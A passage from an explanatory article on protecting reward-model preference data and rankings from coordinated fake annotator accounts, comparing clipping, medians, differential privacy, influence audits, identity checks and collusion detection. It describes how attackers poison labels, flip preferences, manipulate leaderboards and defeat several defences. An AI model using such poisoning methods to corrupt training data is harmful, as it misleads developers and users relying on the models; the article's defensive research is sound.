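A few fake accounts barely move the median, but it fails completely once they match the number of honest annotators. The regularised median does not fail suddenly, because k accounts can move it by at most kL. That bound grows without limit as accounts are added, however, and with 100 accounts the result is 9. Five fake accounts move the mean of clipped reports more than they move either median, but this mean can never exceed 1 because the developer fixed the range in advance. A fixed range is therefore the only protection in the table that still works when nearly all the accounts are fake. It works only if the developer can say beforehand which weights are plausible.

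Under pure differential privacy, k accounts can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^(kε). At ε = 0.1 per account, that factor is 2.7 for ten accounts and 148 for fifty. The actual effect can grow much more slowly. In a mean of n clipped reports, k accounts shift the centre of the noise by at most 2k/n, which is proportional to k. A developer who wants to guarantee an ε of 1 for groups of ten must set ε to 0.1 per account, which takes ten times as much Laplace noise as an ε of 1 per account. Lowering the regularised median's L from 0.1 to 0.01 likewise keeps the combined influence of ten accounts within 0.1, but it also limits ten honest experts to the same total.

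Audits underestimate the effect of large groups. When accounts report numbers that the developer averages, the first-order estimate of a group's effect equals the true effect times the share of reports from everyone else. In the example, the estimate is therefore 91% of the true effect for one false account, but only a third for twenty. Koh and colleagues also study a more exact estimate that recalculates the Hessian without the group's data. Their upper bound on its error grows with the square of the number of examples removed, so doubling the group quadruples the bound.

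A small coalition can change a ranking when scores are close. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) examined seven datasets of pairwise comparisons used to rank competitors such as language models. Changing fewer than 1% of the comparisons could substantially alter both which models came top and the overall order.

### Telling people from accounts

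All these limits apply to accounts. If one person can open *a* accounts, a limit of *L* per account is a limit of *aL* per person, and the developer doesn't know *a*. If *L* = 0.1 and each account costs $20 to set up, moving a score by 1 takes ten accounts and costs $200, or more if the developer checks identities.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) compared identity checks with several other defences. It simulated ten hospitals jointly training a model on real patient records to predict deaths in hospital, while an attacker added fake hospitals. Three robust aggregation rules, including the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, withstood a minority of fakes. Clipping helped only against fakes that sent random updates. When half the participants were fakes trained on real records with flipped labels,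 all of these defences failed.

For the identity checks, an authority such as a licensing board issued each real hospital a digital credential, and the system rejected updates from anyone without one. The model then performed as well as it did without an attack, even when 60% of the would-be participants were fake. But the checks did not stop real hospitals from flipping their own labels. Only identity checks combined with the coordinate-wise median withstood both kinds of attack.

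The checks work only if the issuer is honest and nobody has stolen its signing key. They would also be harder to run for annotators than for hospitals, which already need a licence. A company that pays its annotators usually has some proof of who they are, while one that collects votes from chatbot users may have only an email address. Even a perfect check doesn't stop an attacker from paying real people for their votes.

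Trust scores suit open platforms better because they don't exclude anyone. Solidago, for example, lets untrusted accounts vote but limits their combined voting rights. But when trust depends on past behaviour, honest newcomers start with little influence. Tertulino and colleagues also point out that a patient attacker can build a good reputation before attacking.

Developers can also look for accounts that belong together and give them one shared limit. If ten accounts use two payment methods, counting each payment method as one annotator reduces their combined limit from 10L to 2L. Honest people who share a device or a bank account would also share a limit.

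Behaviour can provide another link. *Fortytwo* (2025) proposes a network of AI models that rank each other's answers, and looks for participants who favour each other. If c is the share of rounds in which one participant ranks another in the top half, the system multiplies the weight of that ranking by

exp(−λ · max(0, c − τ))

where τ is the highest share it tolerates and λ sets the penalty. With τ = 0.7 and λ = 5, a participant who always favours another keeps 22% of their weight in ranking that participant.

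FoolsGold is a defence that gives less weight to participants whose updates are too similar. Tertulino and colleagues found that it stopped fake hospitals that sent similar updates, but not those that varied them slightly. For preference labels, the nearest equivalent to similar updates would be how often two accounts choose the same response. This is weak evidence of collusion, because honest people with the same minority taste also agree unusually often, and colluding accounts can disagree on comparisons they don't care about.

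Removing fake accounts doesn't restore the missing honest data. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied a public system in which users rate AI agents, and recalculated the ratings without feedback that appeared to come from Sybil accounts. This mainly left many agents with no ratings. Likewise, if only fake accounts had labelled a topic in a reward model's training data, removing them would leave that topic with no labels of its own, and the developer would have to pay for new ones.

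### Combining defences

Clipping during training complements auditing afterwards. Clipping limits what an account can do on topics that the audit's trusted comparisons miss, and the audit can reveal a group of accounts that each stayed within the clipping limit. Clipping may also make the audit more accurate. Koh and colleagues' upper bound on the error of their more exact estimate grows with the square of the longest gradient's length, so halving that length cuts the bound to a quarter. The result assumes a convex loss that itself has short gradients, which isn't quite the same as clipping during training. A developer can also record how often clipping shortened each account's gradient, which takes almost no extra computation, although honest dissenters would have high counts too.

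Because of masking, auditors looking for collusion have to add up the effects of all accounts that might belong together and then retrain the reward model without the whole group.

Combining an audit with differential privacy is harder. If the developer removes annotators because of their labels and then trains privately on the rest, one person's labels can determine whether someone else's data are included. The usual privacy proof doesn't cover the removal step. AUP-RLHF solves this by randomizing the removal and including it in the private algorithm. The developer could also audit only with data that the guarantee doesn't protect, such as payment records or test questions that never enter training.

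Robust training can also include an estimate of influence. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing or down-weighting the K comparisons whose labels would change the training gradient most if flipped. The method limits how far the gradient can stray from that of clean, complete data when an attacker flips up to K labels, and this limit includes the error caused by removing honest comparisons. Because K counts individual labels, covering ten accounts with 67 labels each would require a K of 670. Removing that many of the most informative comparisons would probably reduce accuracy somewhat on unusual topics.

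A small trusted dataset could help even when most accounts are fake. Tertulino and colleagues describe an earlier defence, FLTrust, in which the server scores each participant's update against its own clean data. They didn't test it because hospitals form such federations to avoid giving a central server their data. A reward model's developer could more easily collect trusted comparisons, but the few people who labelled them would strongly influence how much weight everyone else received. That influence may be acceptable for factual errors, but it is harder to justify when people disagree about what makes a response good.

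No published study appears to have compared clipping, differential privacy, robust aggregation and audits on the same preference data, with or without colluding accounts. Wu and colleagues tried several defences against flipped labels, and Zhang, Lei and colleagues compared private training methods, but neither group tested all four. The hospital experiment is the closest substitute, but its attackers could send any update, whereas most annotators can only choose between two responses. A direct test would need data that record who made each comparison, as the five-country dataset does, and simulated attackers who control anywhere from one account to a majority.
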